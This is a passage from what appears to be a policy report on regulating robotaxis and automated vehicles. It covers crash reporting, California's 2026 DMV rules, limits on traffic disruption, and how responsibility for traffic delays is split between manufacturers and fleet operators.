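NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The company must report the most serious crashes, such as those with a death or an airbag deployment, within five days. It must report less serious crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage monthly. The order also covers crashes in which the automated vehicle itself makes no contact, as in the four-car example. Waymo's 1,593 stops during the December 2025 power cut would not have required a federal report unless they involved a crash.

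California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further when it updated its rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant change since driverless testing began in 2018. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

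Because the reports include both miles and immobilisations, the state can calculate immobilisations per mile, which San Francisco couldn't do after the power cut. To estimate the delay they cause, it would also need their durations and traffic counts. The hard-braking count covers only the automated vehicle, so it leaves out hard braking by the drivers behind it. It would also miss cars that amplify slowdowns while braking gently, like those in the twenty-car example.

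The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. For example, it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes a faster tool for local emergency officials, an order that gives a company two minutes to direct its cars out of an area. These orders could spare dispatchers long hotline calls like those during the power cut, but they can't move a car that is already stuck.

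Police in California can't ticket a car that has no driver. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does. The state's vehicle code forbids stopping in a way that blocks normal traffic, except when safe operation requires it. A company will usually be able to claim this exception if its car stopped because of uncertainty in its software.

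### A duty not to obstruct and a limit on disturbance

Under a duty not to obstruct, an officer or inspector judges whether a single stop was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty can cover situations that no rule-writer foresaw, such as a fleet whose batteries run flat after a fireworks show. It works poorly for many small delays. If 500 robotaxis each make one defensible two-minute stop a day on a busy two-lane road, other drivers lose about 1,000 vehicle-hours a day by the earlier queue calculation, although perhaps nobody has broken a rule.

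A regulator could set a measured limit on a total, such as blocked-lane minutes per thousand miles, or on a response on a test track, such as how much speed the fifth driver behind the automated vehicle loses. Either limit needs an agreed method, a threshold and a human baseline, which is still missing for blocked lanes. Companies would design their vehicles to meet the limit, so the regulator would have to enforce it alongside a crash limit.

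According to GlobalAutoRegs, China presented the UN group with a way to test whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, which breaks that general duty into 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria and uses simulation, closed sites and real roads. China's representative also told the negotiators that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. Detailed criteria should make inspectors' decisions more consistent, but a vehicle can pass all of them without anyone measuring how much it delays the traffic behind it.

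### Who should answer for traffic effects

Manufacturers of automated vehicles have a good argument for keeping traffic effects out of vehicle approval. They design the car, but they don't control how many people drive at rush hour, how many of the cars an operator puts on one street or how many lanes the street has. A stop that causes a long queue at rush hour can cause none at night. An authority also approves a model once, and owners may then drive it for years in many cities. Manufacturers could also ask why a rule on traffic effects should apply only to them, when adaptive cruise control (ACC) that amplifies slowdowns is already on sale.

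English law gives road authorities the general duty to keep traffic moving. When the government assesses whether an authority has failed in this duty, *Guidance on Intervention Criteria for England* directs it to consider how far another authority's actions were to blame and how neighbouring authorities have performed. On this view, a robotaxi fleet is another source of traffic for the authority to manage.

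A government can attach traffic conditions to a fleet's permit because an operator decides how many cars to run, where and when to run them, and how many remote staff to employ. California's DMV already has the power to limit fleet size and location. The EU regulation leaves member states free to regulate how automated vehicles circulate and how they operate in local transport services. For example, a city could cap a fleet at 300 cars in the centre at rush hour and raise the cap if the total time its cars block lanes stays low.

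Bracknell Forest Council's *Derivation of Disruption Effect Score* (2021) estimates how much road capacity roadworks take away, using the peak-hour traffic, the width of the carriageway and the width the works occupy. The same three figures would also give an estimate for a robotaxi stopped in a lane, which takes away capacity in much the same way.

Permits also have weaknesses. The DMV can impose limits when public safety requires them, so congestion alone may not be enough. This power belongs to the state rather than the city where the delays occur. Fleet permits also don't cover cars bought by private owners, including those with Regulation 157 systems. Approval is a regulator's main chance to influence how these cars follow other traffic.

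The manufacturers' argument is sound for total delay but weak for some of its causes. An engineer can measure on a track whether a car amplifies the slowdown ahead of it, how hard it brakes when someone cuts in and how soon it moves off after a pedestrian has crossed. These properties of the vehicle don't depend on the city's traffic, and Regulation 157 already sets a requirement of this kind, a minimum gap. Approval should cover them, while the operator's permit should cover the number of cars, their hours and the remote staffing.

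Responsibility for a fleet-wide stop like the one in Wuhan is harder to assign, because the fault may lie in the driving software, the operator's central systems or the connection between them. At present, one company often builds the driving system and runs the service, so a regulator knows whom to ask. It will be less clear whom to ask when manufacturers sell automated vehicles to separate operators.
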